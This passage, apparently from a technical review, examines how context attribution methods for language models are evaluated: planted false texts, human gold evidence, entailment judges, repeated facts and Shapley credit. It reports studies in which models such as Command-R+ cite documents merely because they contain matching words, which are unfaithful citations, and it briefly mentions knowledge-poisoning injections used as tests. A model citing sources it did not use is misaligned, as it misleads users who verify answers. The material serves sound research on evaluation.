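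Even in a case that passes the filter, the model might have given the same answer without the planted text. Llama-3.1-8B gave the intended wrong answer 68% of the time with three false texts per question in the HotpotQA database, and 17% of the time with none. Up to a quarter of the apparent successes might therefore have happened without the false texts, and a method that gave those texts low scores in such cases could be right.

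The filter also removes the cases in which the model ignored the planted text, where a good method should give that text a low score. A method that always picks the strangest-looking sentence could do very well on successful injections. Adding cases like the non-influential hints would show that it doesn't track what influenced the model.

Finally, whether a method finds one planted source shows very little about how it divides credit. In the earlier example with A planted, scores of (2, 1, 0), (2, 1.9, 0) and (2, 0, 1.9) all pass the top-1 test, although they differ widely for B and C. Using several planted texts doesn't fix this by itself, because precision and recall check only which sources are in the top $K$. Pairs of texts that work only in combination could partly test how credit is divided, since two equally necessary texts should get roughly equal scores. But TracLLM's results for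 such pairs show only whether both texts were found.

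## Agreement with human annotators

Tests with planted sources work only for text that an experimenter has inserted. For ordinary contexts, researchers often ask annotators to read the question, the answer and the context, and to mark the sources that support the answer. The researchers then compare these marked sources, called the gold evidence, with the sources that a method scores highest.

### Comparing scores with marks

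Precision and recall work as they do for planted sources, with the gold evidence $G$ in place of the planted texts. Two other measures combine them into one number. If $T$ is the set of top-scored sources, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T \cup G|}.$$

Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the model answers 25. The context has six sentences. One gives his date of birth, in February 1943, and another gives the album's release date, in November 1968. The annotator marks these two. An attribution method ranks the release date first, a sentence about the Beatles second and the date of birth third.

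| Sources taken from the top | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A ranking measure such as *average precision* doesn't require a cut-off. It averages the precision at the rank of each gold source, which here gives (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

Some researchers set the cut-off to the number of gold sources, two in this case. Precision, recall and F1 are then always equal, and Jaccard is lower unless all or none of the sources match. An F1 of 0.90 on a single answer corresponds to a Jaccard of 0.82. This cut-off also sets the number of sources returned to the correct number, which a real user wouldn't know.

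### Where the labels come from

HotpotQA includes *supporting facts*, the sentences that annotators marked as necessary to answer each question. In Natural Questions, annotators marked the part of a Wikipedia page that contains the answer. In MS MARCO, annotators graded passages for relevance from 0 to 3, so researchers have to decide which grades count as support.

Most of these labels mark evidence for a question's reference answer. If the model answers wrongly, the gold evidence supports an answer the model didn't give. An evaluator can restrict the comparison to correct answers, but that excludes the errors someone might want to debug.

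*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives guidelines for judging whether a model's output is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). The annotator first decides whether the statement's meaning is clear without seeing the source. Annotators might otherwise use the source to make sense of an unclear statement. "He was 25 years old" passes only if the earlier conversation shows who "he" is and when he was 25. The annotator then sees the source and asks whether one could truthfully say "according to the source", followed by the statement with those details filled in. Everything in the statement has to follow from the source.

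The source can consist of several parts. In one of the paper's examples, a text gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. If each running time were a separate source, none would support the statement alone, so an annotator who judged sources one by one might mark none of them.

Nine trained annotators rated the output of models for conversation, summarisation and describing tables, with five people judging each item. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 92% of the support ratings. Agreement can be high by chance if most ratings are positive, since two people who each said yes at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of items. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level.

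Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the researchers served as the experts and rated 50 examples from each of two datasets. Alpha between annotators and experts was 0.61 for news summaries and 0.54 for conversations. Most disagreements about support in the conversations concerned names. For example, the annotators accepted a document about "mayer" as support for a statement about John Mayer, but the experts didn't.

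### Results for MaxShapley and TokenShapley

In *MAXSHAPLEY*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want search engines to pay websites according to what they contribute to an answer. Their method, MaxShapley, uses a language model to split the answer into key points and score how well each document supports each point, from 0 to 1. It then computes Shapley values for each point, where the value of a set of documents is the highest score in the set. If one document scores 1.0 for a point and another scores 0.7, the first 0.7 is split equally between them and the remaining 0.3 goes to the higher-scoring document, which gives them 0.65 and 0.35.

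The researchers considered the existing labels noisy, so two annotators relabelled 100 questions from HotpotQA, 100 from MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO, with six documents per question. Before discussing their differences, the annotators agreed on 85%, 92% and 86% of the labels respectively. The final labels matched the original ones exactly for more than half of the HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions, but for only a quarter of the MS MARCO questions. An attribution method could therefore score much lower on MS MARCO with one set of labels than with the other.

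With GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley had an average Jaccard index of 0.88 on MuSiQue. Most of these questions have two relevant documents, and picking two of six at random would give about 0.24. A method would score 0.88 if it found both documents for 82% of questions and one for the rest. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens to reach a similar score.

The result depends on the prompts, though. In a smaller test with 30 questions per dataset, MaxShapley scored 0.76 on MuSiQue, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.78 on MS MARCO. Leaving out a step that filters redundant key points raised the MuSiQue score to 0.89 and lowered the other two to 0.81 and 0.73.

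MaxShapley uses a prompt to score whether a document contains the information needed to support a statement, which is close to what the annotators were judging. Its only inputs are the question, the answer and the documents, so it can't distinguish an answer the model copied from the documents from one it remembered. Its high Jaccard score is good evidence that it finds supporting documents. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that human relevance labels measure something related to Shapley attribution but distinct from it.

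Xiao and colleagues used more detailed labels to test TokenShapley, which gives credit to tokens in the context that match the answer's tokens and follow similar text. In QuoteSum, people marked key words in an answer and the passage each came from. In Verifiability-Granular, they marked the passage most relevant to certain words. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| | QuoteSum (1,319 examples) | Verifiability-Granular (197 examples) |
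|---|---|---|
| TokenShapley | 92.5% | 82.2% |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 83.9% | 70.8% |
| Text similarity | 53.4% | 70.1% |

Both datasets supply the answer along with the passages, so the labels can't show what Llama would have relied on to write it. On Verifiability-Granular, a general-purpose text similarity model did about as well as comparing Llama's internal states. TokenShapley's lead also depends on who ran the competing method. With Mistral-7B on the same dataset, TokenShapley scored 13.5 points higher than internal-state similarity when Xiao and colleagues ran both, but only 7 points higher than the result published by the inventors of internal-state similarity.

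On 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, each method selected five sentences. TokenShapley's F1 was 0.417, while ContextCite's was 0.412 with 256 ablations and 0.329 with 8. These scores are low partly because the number of selected sentences was fixed at five. The reported precision and recall imply roughly three gold sentences per question, so even a perfect method would have had a precision of only about 0.65. Text similarity had an F1 of 0.094, so it doesn't always score well against human labels. It probably does better when choosing among a few passages than when finding a few sentences on a long page.

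### What annotators can't see

The AIS study included two models that answered questions without seeing the source document. Annotators still judged that the document fully supported 25% of one model's intelligible answers and 22% of the other's. The document can't have caused these answers, so the models must have got the information from training or the earlier conversation, or guessed correctly.

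A method can also score poorly against human labels because it correctly identifies what caused the answer. Suppose the context in the GPT-4o example also contains a sentence saying that the size of GPT-4o is unknown. That sentence would be the gold evidence for the question. A method that correctly gives its top score to the misread sentence about GPT-4 would then get zero at $k=1$, while a search for sentences that mention GPT-4o could get a perfect score. If annotators instead marked sentences that support the model's actual answer, they would mark none, and every method would have a precision of zero.

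Labels are still useful, because someone who checks an answer needs text that supports it. To verify that Harrison was 25, a reader needs both his date of birth and the release date. If the model had already learned his date of birth in training, removing the sentence that states it might not affect the answer. A method that measures the effect of removing text could then leave that sentence out, and the reader would have to look for it.

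Labels have practical advantages too. Evaluating with them doesn't require removing text, so there is no risk that a damaged context will disrupt the model's output, and the evaluation doesn't favor methods that learn from ablations. The same labels also work for every model, so they can't show that two models relied on different sources.

### Citations that are correct but unfaithful

Users can follow a model's own citations and read the source, so it is natural to grade them by whether the source supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* only if the document was in the context, supports the claim and causally affected it, whereas ordinary evaluation checks for support. They argue that human ratings shouldn't be used to measure faithfulness, because people judge how plausible an explanation looks.

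Their experiment used Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from documents with citations. It answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved documents. Besides adding a phrase that the model had cited a source for to random documents, as described earlier, the researchers added it to two other kinds of document. They counted only cases in which the new answer contained the same phrase:

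| Document that received the phrase | Cases counted | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 936 of 1,344 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 476 of 702 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 of 829 | 290 (55%) |

In one case, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the two documents it had cited before.

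The often-quoted 57% is therefore the rate for one kind of altered document, not the share of the model's everyday citations that are unfaithful. In the Nixon example, the two original citations might well have been faithful. But the result does show that the model will often cite a document just because it contains the right words. A support check would miss this whenever the document also states the fact. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* identifies the lack of ground truth as a main obstacle to better tests.

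Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan ran their version of the test on three search agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited the planted text detectably less often than the original model, and one cited it more often on a dataset of web passages (5.9% against 2.9%). The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or larger, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

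To find out why models cite this way, van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an unrelated document. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of starting a citation relative to ending the sentence.

For a question about the capital of Uganda, the shared name "Uganda" strongly influenced the citation, but the internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. It probably would have been if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from there. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers.

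This suggests that the model can decide whether to cite largely separately from deciding what to answer. It doesn't show that the model ignored the document when answering. The detailed analysis covers only simple questions that share a template and, as *Cited but Unused* (2026) notes, a single model with 8 billion parameters. That model cited exactly the required documents for 0.1% of 6,808 HotpotQA questions, and for 2.4% after the strengthening, though some failures were citations in the wrong format.

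### Replacing annotators with models

Human labels are slow to produce. Even the experienced annotators in the AIS study took 73 seconds on average to rate one conversational answer against one source. At that pace, rating all 42 sentences in a typical HotpotQA context one by one would take one person about 51 minutes.

Researchers therefore often use an *entailment model*, which predicts whether one text implies another. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations, uses one to define two measures. A statement counts towards *citation recall* if its cited sources together entail it. A citation in such a statement counts towards *citation precision* if its source entails the statement on its own, or if the other cited sources do not entail the statement.

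If the answer about Harrison's age cites his date of birth and the release date, both citations are precise, because the age can't be inferred if either is removed. An added citation to the sentence about the Beatles would be imprecise. This test removes citations only from the entailment model's input, so it shows which sources are needed to support the statement, not which ones the original model used.

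Other tools use a language model or an entailment model to judge support, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) lists AttrScore and RAGAS among them. MaxShapley in effect uses a language model as a judge too, so its Jaccard scores of 0.73 to 0.89 against human labels are one measure of how well a language model can replace annotators. These scores can't be compared directly with the 85% to 92% agreement between the two annotators, because that figure is the percentage of labels that matched.

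Automated judges also disagree with each other. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic measures of factual accuracy on 11 datasets and found them inconsistent. The measures were biased against answers that paraphrased heavily or drew on distant parts of the source. A method that finds the right source for a paraphrased statement could therefore lose credit for it.

Repeating a judgement doesn't reveal this kind of error. Patel and colleagues had a language model grade two answers, both of which correctly identified the writer Connie May Fowler as a memoirist and named the same two memoirs. The answers differed only in wording, but one got 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs.

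Another problem is that a model used both to select sources and to grade them will accept its own wrong selections. If an entailment model wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated sentences, it would accept about two in a context containing 40 of them. A method that uses this model to choose sources would return those two sentences, and the model would then grade both as correct. A second judge with the same error rate but independent mistakes would have only a 5% chance of accepting each one.

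In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) used a summariser to shorten retrieved text to about 8% of its length before another model answered from the summary and cited it. Citation precision was 0.86 when checked against the summaries. Mody then looked for original sentences that entailed each summary and checked the citations against those instead, which lowered precision to 0.12.

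Part of that fall may come from the search, which considered only the ten sentences with the most similar wording, required a single sentence to entail the summary, and gave no credit if it found none. The same entailment model accepted the sentences and graded the citations, so its errors in the two steps could be related. Mody says the direction of the resulting bias is unknown and that nobody has calibrated the scores against human judgements. A gap also appeared with a second entailment model on 200 questions, so the gap is less likely to be a quirk of the first model, though both models could share the biases Godbole and Jia describe. Godbole and Jia recommend checking any such measure by hand on the kind of text it will be used for.

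## Facts stated more than once in the context

Long documents often contain the same fact more than once. A company's annual report may give the same profit figure in a table, in the text next to it and again in the summary. Each passage that establishes the fact on its own is a *copy*. Copies interfere with several of the tests described so far. If an experimenter removes one copy, the model can use another, and annotators often mark only one copy as gold evidence.

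### Two copies and an irrelevant sentence

Suppose again that a context has three sentences, but now A and B each state the fact and C is irrelevant. The probability of the answer is 0.9 if A or B is present and 0.1 if both are missing.

Leave-one-out gives all three sentences a score of zero, because at least one copy of the fact always remains. Shapley values split the credit between the two copies, A and B. In half of the orders in which the sentences can be added, A comes before B and raises the probability by 0.8. In the other half, B is already there and A adds nothing, so A's average is 0.4. The same reasoning gives 0.4 for B, and C gets zero.

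| Scores for A, B and C | Drop, k = 1 | Drop, k = 2 | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2.20 | 0.82 |
| Unequal credit (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| One copy named (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 or 2.20 | 0.58 |
| All zero (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 or 2.20 | undefined |

At $k=1$ the drop is zero for every method, including one that always picks C. At $k=2$ the drop is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, but only if the method picks both copies. The last two rows depend on how the experimenter breaks ties. With three sentences, a random tie-break often picks both copies. With 42 sentences and all scores at zero, it would pick both once in 861 tries.

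The LDS in the table uses all eight subsets. Six of them contain at least one copy, and the answer is equally likely in all six. Equal credit predicts a higher probability with two copies than with one, so its LDS is 0.82 instead of 1. Naming only A does worse because it predicts a low probability for the two subsets that contain B without A. Any unequal split gets 0.77, whether it is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, because the LDS depends only on the order of the sums. The LDS of the all-zero scores is undefined because a correlation needs predictions that vary. An evaluator who skips answers with an undefined LDS will hide cases where the method failed completely.

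The keep-only test handles this case better because it shows that either copy is enough. Keeping only A or only B loses nothing, while keeping only C loses 2.20.

More copies make attribution harder for a linear surrogate. When it weights all subsets equally, a copy's weight is the average effect of adding it, and adding it has no effect unless every other copy is missing. With $n$ copies, each one therefore gets $1/2^{n-1}$ of the full effect, compared with $1/n$ for the Shapley value. For two copies, both shares are one half. For five, the surrogate gives each copy 1/16, so all five together get only 31% of the effect. There is also a 36% chance that none of 32 random ablations removes all five copies, in which case the data show no effect. This may partly explain why ContextCite trailed the method of scoring each text alone when Wang and colleagues planted the same instruction in five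 places.

### Necessity, dependence and the source used

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates three easily confused questions: whether a passage is necessary for the answer, whether the answer depends on the fact, and which copy of the fact the model read.

Removing A alone doesn't change the probability, so A isn't necessary, and a score of zero is correct if the score measures necessity. Removing A and B together lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, which shows that the answer depends on the fact. It is a mistake to remove only A and conclude that the model didn't use the document.

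Removing copies can't show which one the model read, no matter how many ablations are run. One model might always use A and use B only if A is missing, while another does the reverse. Both give the answer a probability of 0.9 whenever at least one copy is present, so all eight ablations produce the same results for both models. Any score calculated from those results must also be the same, although the correct attribution is A for the first model and B for the second.

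*Cited but Unused* gives a similar ambiguity as the reason removal methods do poorly at telling whether a claim came from the context or from the model's memory. If another source or the model's memory can supply the same value, removing a source causes only a small drop, whether or not the model used that source.

An experimenter could instead change A to contradict B and see which version the model gives. But the model may give whichever version comes first or fits what it learned in training. The test shows which copy the model follows when the two conflict, which may not be the copy it used when they agreed.

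### How common copies are

Yuan and colleagues looked for copies in two existing benchmarks. MMLongBench-Doc has questions about long PDFs, typically around 28 pages, and marks the pages that contain the evidence. Each question in MMDocRAG comes with 15 candidate quotes, which can be passages or images, and a model has to cite the right ones.

They first listed the facts needed for each answer. A question about a ratio needs two, the numerator and the denominator. They then searched for every place that establishes one of these facts on its own. A *strict* copy gives the same value for the same thing, such as "92%" and "fully 92%". "About a third" is only a *loose* copy of 33%, and a pointer such as "see page 16" doesn't count. In one example, the answer is the highest percentage of polled voters who found a campaign dirtier than earlier ones. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7, but the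 same number also appears in the text of page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

Claude, a language model, did all the annotation following a written protocol. Two people then independently re-annotated 60 questions without seeing its labels. They agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 on both benchmarks). They confirmed all 15 MMLongBench-Doc questions in which Claude found strict copies, and 13 of the 15 from MMDocRAG. The other two had only loose copies.

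Claude found a strict copy outside the gold evidence for 19.5% of the MMLongBench-Doc test questions (30 of 154). In MMDocRAG, 28.1% of questions had a quote outside the gold evidence that established a required fact by itself. These rates are probably too low, because both reviewers also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions per benchmark that Claude had labelled free of them. Applying that miss rate to MMLongBench-Doc gives

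$$0.195 + 0.805 \times \tfrac{2}{15} \approx 0.30,$$

and averaging the two reviewers' separate counts gives 33%. But 15 questions are very few. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 4% to 38%, which would put the true share of questions with copies anywhere between about 22% and 50%.

An earlier sample of 60 questions, which the researchers used to develop the protocol, had a much higher rate of 43%. They couldn't fully explain the gap, so they treat the test sample as the main estimate.

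Copies affected 54% of questions about financial reports and 4% of questions about tutorial slides. More than half of the test questions with copies had one in a different medium from the gold evidence, usually a sentence that restates a chart. A search for similar wording would miss many of these copies.

### Removing one copy and removing them all

To measure the effect on removal tests, Yuan and colleagues built inputs of six pages. Some contained a fact with at least one copy on another page. Others, the controls, contained a fact whose key words or numbers appeared in only one place. They covered text with grey boxes, or replaced lines with a placeholder for a model that read only text, and checked whether correct answers stayed correct. For facts with copies, the results were:

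| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct without the gold evidence | Still correct without any known copy | Correct without the gold evidence, wrong without any copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

The most important result is in the last column. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers survive when only the gold evidence is removed but fail once every known copy is gone, so a test that removes only the gold evidence would count it as unnecessary. Covering random text of the same area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so damage to the page can't explain these failures.

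The number of answers is small, and the intervals are wide (23% to 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol). Every input also contained a copy by design, though this isn't unrealistic. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, an ordinary keyword search returned both the gold page and a copy in its top five pages.

The experiment also failed one of its checks for two models. Among the controls that a model couldn't answer without the document, at most 20% of answers were supposed to survive removal of the gold evidence, but 20.4% did for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In most of these cases, the fact was also elsewhere in the input, for example in a picture. Such answers survive both kinds of removal, so the same problem among the questions with copies would make the values in the last column too low.

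ContextCite had similar difficulties on the same inputs. The researchers ran it with Qwen3-4B, using blocks of text as sources and 128 ablations per answer. When the fact had no copy, the best-ranked gold block had an average rank of 2.7 and a score of 32.8. With a copy present, its average rank fell to 13.0 and its score to 10.1. All the places stating the fact had a combined score of 30.6, nearly as much as the single block had when there was no copy. ContextCite had therefore found the fact but divided the credit among its copies, and a user who read only the top few blocks might have seen none of them.

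This comparison covers only 24 answers with copies and 44 controls. The scores were also fairly unstable, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between runs with 64 and 128 ablations. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the ranking for any one answer.

### What copies do to rankings and benchmarks

Leaving copies out of the gold evidence can also change which system appears best. Yuan and colleagues rescored the published citations of 91 systems on 200 MMDocRAG questions. Their main correction gives credit for a gold quote if the system cited copies that cover the same facts. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, this reversed the order of 238 of the 2,080 pairs (11.4%). The rate was 18.4% among the 34 systems above 0.6, where a leaderboard matters most.

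GPT-4.1 stayed first, but other systems' ranks changed a lot. Claude-3.5-Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and GPT-4.1-mini from 10th to 21st, while a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on the benchmark rose from 20th to 4th. The two models that fell cite about five quotes per question, while the trained Qwen2.5 models cite about two or fewer.

If the gold evidence consists of two quotes that state the same fact, a system that cites only one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 is then 0.67, although the reader has everything needed to check the answer. After the correction, its F1 is 1. In 46% of the MMDocRAG questions, some of the gold quotes were copies of each other, so a system gets a higher original score on these questions if it cites every copy. Accepting valid quotes from outside the gold evidence hardly changed the ranking on its own.

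The MMDocRAG systems write their own citations, but the same thing should happen when researchers compare attribution scores with gold evidence. A method that selects only one copy of a repeated fact will lose recall if the annotators marked every copy, and may get no credit if they marked a different one.

Finding the copies automatically is difficult. Matching numbers and quoted phrases had a precision of only 0.21 when checked against the human reviewers' judgements, since a figure such as 41% can mean different things in the same document. Two open models that judged each quote did better, but one missed 24 and the other 13 of the 49 copies that Claude had found in a different medium. The better of the two, InternVL3-8B, had the same recall as Claude (0.87) and a precision of 0.65, compared with Claude's 0.74, so a stronger judge might be good enough.

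Some benchmarks create the gold evidence by removing parts of the context instead of using annotators. DocAttriBench masks each element of a page in turn and selects as evidence the one whose removal makes the answer least likely. It also filters out ambiguous cases, including those where the page repeats the information. Of the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, DocAttriBench retained 68% of those without repeated information and 37% (11 of 30) of those with it.

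They didn't have the benchmark's filtering records, so they can't be sure that the filter caused the difference. But the same gap appeared for every type of evidence, including charts and tables. The locations that the benchmark keeps are nearly always right, but a removal method evaluated on it will be tested on relatively few of the questions that such methods handle worst.

### Removing whole sets of copies

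If removing one copy of a fact is uninformative, we can remove all the copies together. In the example, we could treat A and B as a single source. Removing it causes a drop of 2.20 at $k=1$. Scores of 1 for the pair and 0 for C then give a perfect LDS, and leave-one-out also works.

The hard part is knowing which sources belong together. Yuan and colleagues tried to automate this for a given piece of evidence:

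1. A model reads the evidence and writes down the fact it provides, along with the key numbers and names.
2. A search collects other blocks of text that contain those key strings or resemble the fact.
3. The model checks whether each block establishes the same fact with the same value on its own.
4. The experimenter covers the original evidence and every block that passed.

For the three models in the main comparison, this lowered the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38%. Covering every block that contained an annotated copy lowered it to 20–24%, so the automatic version achieved about 78% of the possible reduction. Covering the same amount of unrelated text had almost no effect.

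Skipping the check in step 3 and covering every block that contained a key string removed the answer even more effectively, leaving only 8% to 21% of answers correct. But it covered three times as much area, and only 27% of the additional blocks were real copies, compared with 61% for the checked version. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% with the check. With so much text covered, it is harder to attribute a wrong answer to the loss of the fact.

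The automatic search also found only about 55% of the pages with copies across whole documents, short of the researchers' target of 70%. It did better in the masking experiment because only copies among the six pages matter there. It searches only text, so it misses copies that appear only as pictures. If even one copy remains, the answer may stay the same, and the experimenter could again conclude that it doesn't depend on the fact.

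Grouping can also help with citations. In the work on compressed contexts described earlier, Mody tried merging near-duplicate sentences and citing every member of each group. This gives readers all the places to check without suggesting that the model used a particular one. Merging by similarity would probably not connect a sentence with the chart it restates.

### Redundant, complementary and jointly necessary documents

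Sources can depend on each other without being copies. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 fictional questions for each of three relationships between documents. Redundant documents each contain the whole answer. Complementary documents each contain a different part of it, such as the profession of one of two people. Jointly necessary documents provide the answer only in combination, as when one names a country's capital and another gives the weather in that city.

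Shapley values can't distinguish these relationships. Suppose that two equally important documents together raise the log-probability of an answer by 2.20:

| | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 1.10 each |
| Complementary | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.10 each |
| Jointly necessary | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.10 each |

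Shapley values divide the total effect among the documents, so two equally important documents always get half each, and the values are the same in every row. The effect of removing one document does differ between rows. Nematov and colleagues found that complementary and redundant pairs also produced similar scores with real models. They conclude that users also need to know how the top-scored documents interact.

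In their example of redundancy, two documents describe how people greet each other in the fictional town of Blimpton. The researchers gave Mistral-7B ten documents, including these two, and whichever of the two came first received the higher score. When the researchers swapped the order, the scores swapped too, which they describe as a position bias.

The model's answers suggest that the higher score may instead correctly identify the document whose wording the model followed. With one document first, the model wrote that people greet each other by "touching elbows", which is that document's wording. With the other first, it wrote of an "elbow-touch greeting", the other document's wording. The test measures the probability of the exact answer, and a document that contains the same words makes those words more likely. So when copies state the same fact in different words, removing them can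 give some evidence about which one the model used, even though either copy supplies the fact.

For jointly necessary documents, every method gave much more credit to the document that contained the final answer than to the one that linked it to the question. This held for all three models and in both orders. In one example, the question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on a planet. One document says that this actor is Lyra Vael, and another says that she earns about 50 million credits per project. The salary document got most of the credit.

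Nematov and colleagues regard this as a failure to credit the linking document. But if only two documents matter, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between the effects each has when it is alone in the context. The unequal scores therefore suggest that the salary document made the answer more likely even without the linking document. A model that sees only one salary in the context might guess that it belongs to the right person. The scores could be faithful to the model and still unhelpful to a reader, who needs both documents to check the answer.

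The same study also found the best possible set of documents to remove, which most top-k comparisons don't include. Each question from Natural Questions had only ten documents, five of them relevant, so the researchers could try every set of a given size. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the five documents that leave-one-out ranked highest included 59% of the best set of five, compared with 50% for a random choice. Exact Shapley values reached 78%, and ContextCite reached 73% with 100 ablations. Leave-one-out seems to be a poor guide to larger removals when several documents can contribute to the same answer. Even exact Shapley values can miss part of the best set, because they average over all sets instead of identifying the most damaging one.

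Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, adapted KernelSHAP to estimate Shapley values for retrieved documents. They left out its marginal-contribution step because they think it assumes that documents are independent, and retrieved documents often overlap. Their version, PMCSHAP, pairs each subset of documents with its complement, repeats the estimate on many samples of these pairs, and averages the results.

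In tests with five documents per question, PMCSHAP came closer to the exact Shapley values than plain KernelSHAP. The documents were random MS MARCO passages rather than pairs chosen for their overlap, so the tests don't show how much PMCSHAP improves the estimates for copies. They also don't show whether a Shapley value is the right score for a copy.

### Whether copies should share credit equally

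Equal credit follows from symmetry, one of the rules that define the Shapley value. If two sources make the same difference to every possible set of the other sources, they must get the same score. Patel and colleagues want this property because they use scores to pay websites, and paying one of two identical contributors more than the other would seem arbitrary. They reject leave-one-out for this purpose because it can give both contributors nothing.

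But a source's fair share of a reward doesn't measure how much the reward would fall without that source. In *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, You (2026) points out that a model in a collection of AI models can get a positive Shapley value even if the others can fully reproduce its behaviour. Likewise, A in the example has a Shapley value of 0.4, yet deleting it changes nothing.

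Symmetry also doesn't determine how much credit there is to share. Patel and colleagues describe a family of rules in which the total credit for a point supported by $t$ sources is

$$g_\lambda(t) = 1 + \lambda(t-1), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The sources split this total equally if they support the point equally well. With $\lambda=0$, which MaxShapley uses, two copies get 0.5 each. With $\lambda=1$ they get 1 each, and with $\lambda=0.5$ they get 0.75. A higher $\lambda$ rewards corroboration, which makes sense if two newspapers confirmed a story separately, but much less if one reprinted the other's article. Patel and colleagues suggest merging such copies or capping the reward.

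Even with $\lambda=0$, a website can gain credit by copying. If it posts four reprints of someone else's article and all five versions are in the context, splitting the credit equally gives that website 80% and the original publisher 20%.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) compares three ways to divide credit among publishers. One splits it equally between everyone who published the information, another gives it all to whoever reported it first, and the third credits each publisher for what it adds to what the others could provide. All three are Shapley values of differently defined games. How copies should share credit therefore depends on what counts as a contribution in the game, and calling a score a Shapley value doesn't settle that.

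For debugging, finding every copy of a fact matters more than how the method splits credit among the copies. If two web pages in the context recommend glue on pizza, an engineer who deletes only one will probably get the same bad answer again. Someone verifying a correct answer needs only one copy of each fact, so a method that lists five copies of one fact before the first mention of another wastes their time.

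Equal credit is hardest to defend when it is meant to show which copy the model read. If the model always reads copy A and reads copy B only when A is missing, the accurate split is 100 to 0. A 50 to 50 split shows only that removing text can't distinguish the two copies.

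## Facts the model already knows

A supporting passage can score near zero even if nothing else in the context repeats it, because the model may have learned the same fact in training. The model can then state the fact without the passage, and the experimenter can't delete the fact from the model's memory.

This may explain the very low scores in the Askin example, where Llama-3-8B read an article about the politician and answered that he represented the Liberal Party. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report a top ContextCite score of 0.0391 and a second-highest score of 0.0127. These are changes in log-odds, so the top sentence multiplied the odds of the answer by only about 1.04. If the answer's probability were 90% with that sentence, it would be 89.6% without it.

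Llama may well have known Askin's party already, but it could also have got it from another sentence in the article, which refers to "Askin and the Liberals". Running the model without the article would help to distinguish these explanations. If the answer stayed likely, the model knew it already, and if it became unlikely, the information was probably spread over several sentences. The published example doesn't include the answer's probability without the article.

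Suppose sentence A is the only part of a context that states the answer:

| | Probability with A | Probability without A | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that hasn't learned the fact | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| Model that has learned it | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Shapley values don't help here, because they only divide up the total effect of the context, which is 0.05 for the second model.

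### Two readings of a low score

For contributive attribution, 0.05 is the correct score, since the text made almost no difference. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list such scores as a potentially unintuitive behaviour of ContextCite, separately from its failure modes. The low score is also useful for debugging, because an engineer can tell from it that deleting A won't change the answer.

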